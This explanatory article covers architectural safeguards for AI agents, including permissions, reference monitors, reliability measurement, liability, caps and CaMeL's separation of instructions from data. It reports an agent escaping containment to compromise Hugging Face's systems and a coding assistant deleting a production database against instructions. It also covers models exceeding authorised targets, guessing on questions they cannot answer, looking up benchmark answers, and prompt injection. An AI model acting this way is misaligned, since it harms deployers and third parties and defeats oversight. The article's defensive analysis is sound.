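# Architectural safeguards for deploying AI systems that are not fully reliable

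## The idea of safe deployment without an error-free model

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing records or paying money. Agents make errors, and architectural safeguards keep those errors from doing serious harm. These safeguards include permissions that limit what an agent can do, records of what somebody asked it to do, checks on its actions, and legal and financial rules that settle who pays when something goes wrong. Together they make up the agent's architecture, which is everything around the model at its core. A writer for the IEEE Computer Society sums up this approach by describing AI models as "unreliable elements embedded within reliable architectures".

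The idea became urgent for AI when companies went from asking a model for advice to letting it act. People can ignore bad advice, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that when an AI acts, an error in its reasoning leads to an action, and there may be nobody in between to catch it.

### The model and the system around it

People use "model" and "system" loosely, which causes problems in both law and engineering. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that official definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of a neural network's structure and its trained parameters, the numbers it acquires in training.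 A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and passes on outputs. In a game-playing program, the model produces a probability for each possible move and other software makes the move, so the ability to act belongs to the system. The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act similarly. In its reading, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

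Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the behaviour. An Italian case from 2023 shows the limits of this distinction. The data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. The disputed data may have remained in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

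The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) places this change at deployment, when tools and permissions let a model carry out its plans on real software. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) suggests that a modest model that must queue its proposals for review may be safer in practice than a stronger one with direct access and sparse records. That is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement, but there is some experimental support for treating the model and the system around it separately. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes experiments that kept a system's rules and records fixed while disabling the reasoning part, killing it mid-task, feeding it false testimony, or replacing it with a panel of language models. Some reliability properties changed with the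 reasoning part, while others depended on the rest of the system. For example, the system's record alone was enough to reconstruct which obligations were still open.

### Authority, mandate, liability and insurance

A shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's authority is everything it can technically do. If its credentials open the shop's whole payments account, its authority covers the whole account, even if the shop intended something narrower. Engineers can narrow this authority, for instance with a reference monitor, a small tamperproof component that every action must pass through. The agent's mandate is what it has permission to do, who gave that permission, and on whose behalf it acts. Here, its mandate is to refund customers whose returns meet the shop's terms.

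Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It might fall on the developer, which built the model, or on the deployer, which put it to use (here, the shop). Insurance is a contract under which an insurer collects a premium and in return pays for certain losses. It matters because victims may not be compensated if the liable party can't pay.

In commerce between people, the law of agency has long allocated authority and liability among a principal, the agent appointed to act on their behalf, and the outsiders the two deal with. The principal keeps a right of control over the agent. *AI Agents are not ready* gives a reason to doubt that this law carries over to AI agents. Agency law is based on a relationship between two parties, but several firms shape what an AI agent does. One trains the model, another runs it, another builds the application, and others supply tools and data.

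The architectural school holds that safety depends on the four parts fitting together. An agent should be able to do only what its mandate requires. It will still make errors within that mandate, so an identifiable party should be liable for any harm it can do there and have the money or insurance to pay.

A model's reliability and alignment still affect how often the safeguards are needed. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does its task and how bad its failures are. Alignment is how far a model's own behaviour follows what its developers and users intend. There is disagreement about how much safety should depend on the model and how much on the safeguards.

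Each of the four parts can fail to fit the others:

- **Authority.** A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a working business, despite explicit instructions not to, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) records.
- **Mandate.** Air Canada let a chatbot answer customers' questions about bereavement fares with nothing to hold its answers to the airline's written policy, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that a ceiling on transactions would not have applied, since the chatbot only made a statement.
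- **Liability.** The person who nominally oversees an AI system can become liable by default while lacking real control over it, a problem that the British trade association techUK (2026) has raised.
- **Insurance.** A deployer may find that its policy for professional mistakes excludes automated ones and that the model vendor's contract disclaims them too, according to a blog post, tianpan.co's *nobody will underwrite your agent* (2026).

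DeBardeleben argues that liability gives a firm reason to prevent harm but is not enough on its own, and that it has to be turned into limits and checks before an AI agent acts. The fear of losing the job can deter a clerk from hiding a mistake, whereas a penalty affects an agent only through whatever its owners change afterwards. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that the duty should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, backed by insurance, bonds or money in escrow. Victims currently have weaker protection than that. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) observes that users' recourse after harm depends on human processes, and proposes that providers lock up a deposit that pays out automatically when a user proves a broken promise.

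An incident in July 2026 raises some doubt about the thesis. OpenAI was testing how well an agent could exploit security weaknesses. The agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. By DeBardeleben's account, the agent never abandoned its task, because it was still looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore asks how success on a test could turn into real authority over somebody else's systems. The question is a good one, but the incident is also a problem for the architectural approach, because the containment that failed was itself an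 architectural safeguard.

### Origins in the study of accidents

The oldest precursor of these safeguards is defence in depth, a term engineers borrowed from the military. Several layers of protection stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and each layer exists because the others may fail. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, tries to prevent fires, installs equipment to detect and extinguish the ones that start anyway, and makes sure the reactor can still shut down safely.

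Layers help much less when they fail together. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring seal behind the first, but the first seal's failure led to the second's. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the spare seal made matters worse by persuading managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather.

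After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of problems of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems with two properties, both defined in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow claimed that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

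Perrow argued that extra safeguards do not solve this because they add complexity. The Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems of this type where an accident would be catastrophic.

A group of researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations, which came to be called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, and related work covered air traffic control and the power grid. Members of these organisations study near misses as carefully as accidents and distrust simple explanations. Some members watch operations at all times, and teams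 rehearse for surprises. Anyone who sees a danger can stop the work, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

Leveson and colleagues, writing as engineers, criticise both Perrow and the reliability researchers. They argue that Perrow's categories predict accidents badly, since nuclear weapons rank among the most dangerous systems but have never detonated by accident, while mining ranks low and kills many people. The reliability researchers picked organisations with good safety records and credited those records to whatever practices they found there. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors that barely interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Similarly, the sailor's power to abort a landing works because it can only move the system to a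 state that is almost always safe.

This criticism leads to the principle behind the architectural case, that safety "is a system property, not a component property". NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every part of it worked as specified. The landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was expected, but the software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut the engines off while the craft was still descending. Conversely, a system can be safe with unreliable components if its designers make sure that a component's failure does not put the whole system in a dangerous state. They do not need to foresee every failure to do this, since, as Dulac and colleagues remark, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed all the ways it might sink.

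The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applied this research to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot manage it. His example is face recognition, which South Wales police used in 15 deployments at public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, which made 91.3% of all alarms false. A police force might cope with that if staff check every alarm before anyone acts on it. An officer with the same software in a body camera has no time to check when facing someone who may be armed.

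Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch the human team for overconfidence or flagging attention, and to have the power to halt operations. This power fits a little awkwardly with a programme for limiting what AI can do, although halting, like aborting a landing, is usually a step towards safety. Leveson and colleagues had already raised a harder problem, which is that the organisations taken as models had stable technology and knew almost everything technical about it. AI agents are neither as stable nor as well understood, and tianpan.co notes that an agent's failure rate can drift every time somebody edits its instructions. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) nevertheless sketches how teams of coding agents might adopt the same organisations' habits.

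### The refund agent in figures

In a hypothetical example, a shop's refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An ordinary error, such as a refund to a customer who was not entitled to one, costs the shop $50.

One in 10,000 of the errors would cost $1,000,000 if the agent had unrestricted access to payments. This is a severe loss, meaning a rare loss far larger than the usual cost of an error. Its size depends on what the shop allows the agent to access, and the shop can change that access without modifying the model.

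## How reliable AI agents are and what fewer errors achieve

The refund agent's 1% error rate is invented. Real agents do worse on researchers' tests, although many of those tests are harder than deciding a refund. The most accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, completes 80% of its tasks.

A success rate also leaves out much of what a deployer needs to know. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, the deployer can learn which ones they are and give them to a person, which isn't possible if the agent fails on a different tenth each day. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They separate reliability from capability (here, how often an agent succeeds).

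### Four dimensions of reliability

The researchers studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other dangerous industries think about reliability, and found the same four concerns under different names. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
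| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success despite faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad are the results? | Compliance with rules, severity of harm |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task's score is

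(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that gets a refund request right in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that gets it wrong in all five. Three right out of five gives only 0.04. Consistent failure counts as consistency because accuracy already covers whether the agent is right.

An earlier version of this formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all, so the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, is too low. On the dashboard, which uses the corrected formula, the scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

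Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which refunds to check.

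The safety score is

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does).

The rules for a customer service agent include checking who the customer is and refunding the right amount. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions. They reason that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not get a good score just because its average is high.

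### What two years of new models changed

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026, and uses two benchmarks. The researchers tested the models on 165 questions from GAIA, which take several steps to answer, such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found mistakes in them. In these tasks, an agent deals with a simulated customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should.

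The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions using typos and abbreviations like those of real users, made tools fail, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose only a little. The four newest models in the study (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) are all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. They are also slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

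Calibration has improved, but discrimination has not improved much, and on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. Discrimination scores across the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This is a problem for a shop that relies on its agent to flag its own doubtful refunds. Agents also lose between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers suggest is because a larger model has more ways to go about a task.

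Recent models also break fewer rules, but the most common violations on τ-bench are still wrong charges and refunds, the kind of mistake the shop has to worry about.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes only 16.7% of its tasks but scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. The most accurate agent scores 0.85. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score roughly halves between these two agents, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the share of failed tasks falls to about a quarter, from 83% to 20%. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap looks smaller when shortfalls are compared instead of scores.

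Rabanser and colleagues don't expect agents' reliability to keep rising in a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They concede that if the trend did continue that way, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering as a separate problem if accuracy got high enough. For an agent that works alone where the stakes are high, they put that threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Their experiments can't settle whether progress will slow or whether these agents will reach the threshold.

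The study has other weaknesses. It covers only two benchmarks, with only one set of surrounding software for each. An older language model, GPT-4o, judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in models' output where they could, which probably makes agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. In earlier runs, many agents had looked up GAIA's answers online, a loophole the researchers closed for the final version. The study also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the newest models.

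### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Some evidence on newer models comes from a narrower test of whether they admit when they don't know an answer. An agent that admits it doesn't know the refund policy gives the shop a chance to bring in a person, whereas an agent that guesses may pay the wrong customer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy.

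The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The others are questions it declined or answered only in part. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest therefore has a rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which answers the most questions correctly, seems to have a much higher rate.

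Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Other models guess less often. The third-lowest rate of guessing, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, which suggests that a model doesn't need much knowledge to avoid guessing.

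These rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer and its successor GPT-6 Astra on 51%, while accuracy rose by four points. Both guessing rates come from the older set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the rates above. The change over a full year is larger. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67 on a harder set.

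This is much faster progress than the Princeton researchers found. The test covers only answers to factual questions, so an agent could do well on it and still handle a long task badly. But the progress gives some support to the researchers' suggestion that a dimension of reliability improves when developers aim at it.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent usually takes many steps to finish a task, so small error rates add up. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single bad step ruins the task. The chance of getting through 70 steps is then 0.99^70, or about 50%. If a better model cuts the errors per step tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance rises to 93%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an otherwise useless agent worth deploying for long tasks.

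This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors may cluster, for example if a confusing request causes mistakes at every step while ordinary requests cause none. If every step failed in 1% of tasks and no step failed in the rest, the average error rate per step would still be 1%, but 99% of tasks would succeed. Errors can also lead to further errors. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, the chatbot's behaviour became stranger as conversations went on, so the company limited their length.

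The other assumption is that nothing corrects the errors. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any damage, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 70 steps, repairing half of its errors raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. Repairing 90% of them raises it to 93%, the same as lowering the error rate to 0.1% without repairs.

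To repair an error, an agent has to notice it, and the weak scores for discrimination suggest that agents often don't. The error also has to be reversible. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and try again, but the refund agent can't easily take back money that has reached a stranger's bank account. An attempted repair may also make things worse, which the formula leaves out.

There is little direct evidence here about how well agents correct themselves. Most agents in the Princeton study score close to 1 for coping with faulty tools, but these high scores come partly from the software around the model. In the published test procedure, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. A fault affects one call in five, but after the retries only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*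 lists how errors compound over long runs among the questions that still need research.

### A better model, a cap, or both

The shop's refund agent makes ten errors a day, which cost $500 at the usual $50 each. One error in 10,000 costs $1,000,000, which adds $100 to the average cost of an error, or $1,000 a day. The expected loss, or average over a very long run, is therefore about $1,500 a day.

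The shop could switch to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, have software outside the model cap each refund at $500, or do both.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per day | Average time between $1,000,000 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $1,500 | 1,000 days (under 3 years) |
| Ten times fewer errors | $150 | 10,000 days (about 27 years) |
| $500 cap on each refund | $500 | No such loss |
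| Both | $50 | No such loss |

The better model has a much lower expected loss than the cap, but expected loss is only an average. On nearly every day the original agent costs the shop about $500, and the other $1,000 of the expected loss comes from a $1,000,000 loss that may not happen for years. The chance of at least one such loss within a year is about 31% with the original agent and about 4% with the better model. If a loss that large would bankrupt the shop, 4% a year is still a serious risk, and the $150 in the table doesn't reflect that.

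The cap removes this risk but does not prevent the ten ordinary errors a day. It also adds work that the table leaves out, because somebody now has to handle every legitimate refund above $500. And it works only if the severe loss would have been a single payment. An agent that can send 2,000 refunds of $500 can still lose $1,000,000, so the shop would also want a limit on the daily total.

The figures for the better model depend on all kinds of error falling in proportion. Suppose the new model makes a tenth as many ordinary errors but as many severe ones as before. Ordinary errors would then cost $50 a day and severe ones still $1,000, for a total of $1,050. The shop would see its day-to-day losses drop by 90% and might conclude that the agent had become safe, even though the risk of a ruinous loss had not changed.

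Severe errors could also fall fastest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This improvement is far bigger than any in the Princeton study, although OpenAI designed the test and graded its own model.

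Accuracy is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. Two agents on Princeton's dashboard have almost the same accuracy (79% and 80%), but one broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks and the other in about 1%.

### How much testing can prove

A developer might promise that its new model makes severe errors less than once in a million requests. The shop could try to check this by running the agent and waiting to see whether a severe error occurs.

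If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* requests in a row pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once enough requests in a row have passed to bring that chance below 5%. For small values of *p*, this takes about 3/*p* requests, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that the rate is below one in a million, the shop needs 3 million requests without a severe failure. At 1,000 a day, that takes 3,000 days, or about eight years. One in a million is also the severe failure rate of the original agent (1% of requests go wrong, and one in 10,000 of those is severe). So after eight years without a severe failure, the shop could say only that the new model is better than the old one. To show that it is ten times better, the shop would need 30 million requests, or about 82 years. One severe failure along the way would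 raise the first requirement from 3 million requests to about 4.7 million.

A drop in ordinary errors is much easier to confirm. The original agent makes about 300 of them a month and the better model about 30, so the shop can verify that improvement quickly, but it largely has to assume that severe errors have fallen too.

A hundred shops with the same agent could pool their records and reach 3 million requests in a month, and a developer could run millions of simulated requests in even less time. But pooled records are useful only if the shops give the agent similar tools and similar work, and simulated requests only if they resemble the real ones, including the unusual request that causes the severe error. The Princeton researchers similarly note that the classical definition of reliability in engineering assumes that engineers know what demands a system will face. An agent may meet web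 pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list.

OpenAI's result of 0% has the same limit. If a model passed all 300 cases in a test, we could only conclude from the rule of three that its failure rate in cases of that kind is probably below 1%.

After a model update, the count of clean records may have to start again. The researchers warn that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the newer model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it commonly strays beyond its task. He was summing up his own view and other users' reactions, not a controlled test. Even if he is only partly right, eight years of clean records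 for one version would be little evidence of the next version's reliability.

Reliability is even harder to test in aviation, where the target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that a plane meets this target, and no manufacturer can fly that many hours before selling a plane. Aviation standards therefore also govern how engineers build the software. One of them, DO-178C, requires flight software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models generally don't meet this requirement.

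The refund cap can meet that requirement because it is short, ordinary software that compares each refund with $500. An engineer can read the rule, try a refund of $501, and check that there is no other route to the payments account. The cap could still contain a mistake, but an engineer wouldn't need to test 3 million requests to find it.

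## Limiting what the system can do

The shop's $500 cap is useful only if it is enforced on every refund. An agent that finds a password to the payments account in a settings file could bypass the cap and pay out any amount. Engineers therefore try to put limits where the agent cannot avoid or change them.

### One refund on its way to the payment system

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 coat arrived torn. The model reads the message, looks up the order, and produces text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. A language model can only produce output, so no money moves until ordinary software reads that text and calls the tool.

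*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends putting the check at this point. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which published the paper, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway compares the refund request with the shop's written rules. If any rule forbids the request, or if no rule permits it, the gateway blocks it. Otherwise, the gateway passes the request to the refund tool, and the payment system sends the customer $60.

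The rules can be very short. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets an employee called John process refunds. The text gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below $500, so the gateway would block John from processing a refund of exactly $500. The mistake does little harm, and anyone who reads the rule closely can find it.

The facts a rule checks must also be correct. In another of AWS's examples, the gateway forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. AWS notes that some facts, such as a customer's membership tier, come from a digital token that the model can't alter, while others come from the model's own request. Here the order date comes from the request, so if the model gets it wrong, the gateway checks the wrong date. The shop would do better to take the date from its order records.

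### Three conditions from 1972

The gateway is a modern version of the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and one of them might write a program that seized control of the machine from inside. Anderson's panel proposed a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

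- It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs can skip the check, security depends on those programs too, and they have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, fell short. The hardware confined each program to its own part of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. One could call the operating system itself the monitor, but it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Anderson also didn't think that hiring people to attack a system could prove it secure. Such teams had always succeeded so far, but a failure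 would show only that the team hadn't found a flaw.

The shop can meet the first two conditions by giving the agent no permission to edit the rules and by setting up the payment system to accept refunds only from the gateway. The third condition is harder to meet because, although the refund rule takes a minute to read, the gateway that applies it is a large commercial product that the shop mostly has to trust. Anderson's design also assumes that the system identifies each user correctly, so a thief with John's password can make any refund that John can.

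*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that an AI model meets none of the three conditions. Text that a model reads can change its behaviour, the model can't reliably act as a gate, and nobody can inspect its billions of parameters as they would a short program. This is a good reason not to rely on a model to enforce its own limits. The model's behaviour still matters, because the monitor only decides which actions are permissible and the model chooses among them.

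### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A reference monitor enforces its list of permissions even if the list was written carelessly. The list should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. The refund agent needs to read orders and return money to the card used to pay for them, but it doesn't need to pay suppliers, change prices or add new bank accounts.

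The Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database in 2025 had more authority than its task required. Its instructions prohibited the deletion, but it still had the technical power to delete live data. A coding assistant needs a database to test its work, but a copy is enough. If the assistant's credentials had given it access only to a copy, the same error would have destroyed only the copy. A more obedient model would also have prevented the loss, but a deployer can check what credentials give access to before the work starts, and can't check in the same way whether a model will obey.

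Least privilege doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, in which somebody induces a program with more authority than they have to misuse it. The term dates from 1988. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces the problem to programs that confuse the authority to act with the choice of what to act on. A customer can't open the shop's order records, but the agent can, and the customer tells it which order to look at. If the customer gives somebody else's order number, the agent may reveal that person's address or refund their purchase. The shop can't take away the agent's access to other people's orders, because the agent has to deal with all of them over a day.

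The remedy is to narrow the agent's authority for each request. In Tallam's design, an agent can do only what everyone in the chain of delegation is authorized to do. The shop may refund any order, but a customer may ask only about their own, so an agent acting for the shop at a customer's request can act on only that customer's orders. If it hands part of the work to another agent, that agent gets the same authority or less. Tallam built the core of this system, which worked out the permissions correctly in every trial, taking a few millionths of a second each time. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

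### Caps, delays and undo

Capping the size of each action does not stop a system from repeating an error. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found that while handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably not have helped. Knight had also set firm-wide limits, but the SEC found that its controls could not block orders that exceeded them.

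The refund agent could fail in a similar way, so the shop also needs a daily cap. If genuine refunds rarely exceed $60,000 a day, the shop might set the cap at $75,000. Customers with genuine claims have to wait once the agent reaches the cap, so it can't be too low. Somebody should find out why the agent reached it, or the same fault could cost another $75,000 the next day.

A daily cap is more complicated than a cap on each refund because it requires a running total. AWS deliberately left memory of past requests out of its rule language to keep decisions fast and predictable, so other software must keep the total and supply it to the rule. That software must count each refund before it checks the next one. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could each fit under the cap but jointly exceed it.

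The shop can also limit the total refund on each order to what the customer paid. This stops the agent from refunding the same coat twice. Unlike a daily cap, it doesn't delay refunds to genuine customers on a busy day.

Read-only access is stricter. An agent that can only look up orders and draft refunds for an employee to issue can't pay the wrong person itself, but a misleading draft may lead the employee to do so. The agent can still reveal private information.

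The form of access also affects risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* compares agents that operate a mouse with agents that send commands to software. A single click may confirm a deletion. Commands are often easier to audit, but one command may affect many files at once. For the shop, a dedicated refund tool is safer than letting the agent click through the payments website. The gateway can check the tool's requests because they include the order and the amount, whereas a mouse click gives only a screen position.

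Delay gives people time to catch a mistake. The shop could hold all refunds until the evening and cancel the wrong ones before any money leaves. But a delay helps only if somebody checks for mistakes. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent emails that identified an error, and the firm didn't act on them. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts.

Some mistakes can be undone. The system can hide a customer's record and erase it a month later instead of immediately, and the shop can keep backups that the agent has no permission to touch. The system can cancel store credit more easily than it can recover a bank transfer, but it can't take back private information once a stranger has read it. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its consequences. For example, if the agent wrongly cancels an order and the warehouse sells the coat to someone else, restoring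 the record won't recover the coat.

Tallam proposes six alternatives to simply allowing or refusing an agent's action: pausing, deferring the action, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, and rolling the action back. Tallam does not measure how much harm these alternatives prevent.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Agents read text that strangers wrote, such as emails and web pages, and may follow instructions in it. This problem is called prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named it, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it happens because a language model receives its user's instructions and the stranger's text in one stream. Nobody knows a reliable way to make the model obey the user's instructions and treat the stranger's text only as information.

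In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The second model may still return a false value, such as the wrong email address, which then goes into an otherwise correct plan.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Suppose an employee asks an agent to refund the return described in the latest email from the warehouse. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

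1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number, looks up the order and makes the refund.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs the order number, the model without tools reads the email and returns a number.
4. The interpreter labels that number with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Anything the program works out from the number inherits the label.
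5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule. The shop's rule might say that a refund can go only to a card in its own order records. If the card number came from the email, the interpreter refuses or asks the employee.

The planning model never reads the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

CaMeL assumes that whoever gives the instruction is trustworthy, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) identifies as a limitation. This is a problem for the refund agent because its requests come from customers. The shop could write a fixed instruction to handle each return under the shop's terms, and treat the customer's whole message as untrusted data. Customers could then influence which order the agent looks at but could not give it a new task.

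The planning model also has to write its program before it sees any results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, the researchers therefore had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance. They consider this a modest job that a deployer does once for each set of tools. CaMeL's rules also check each tool call separately, so they can't govern the order of events, a limit that *CaMeLoT* addresses.

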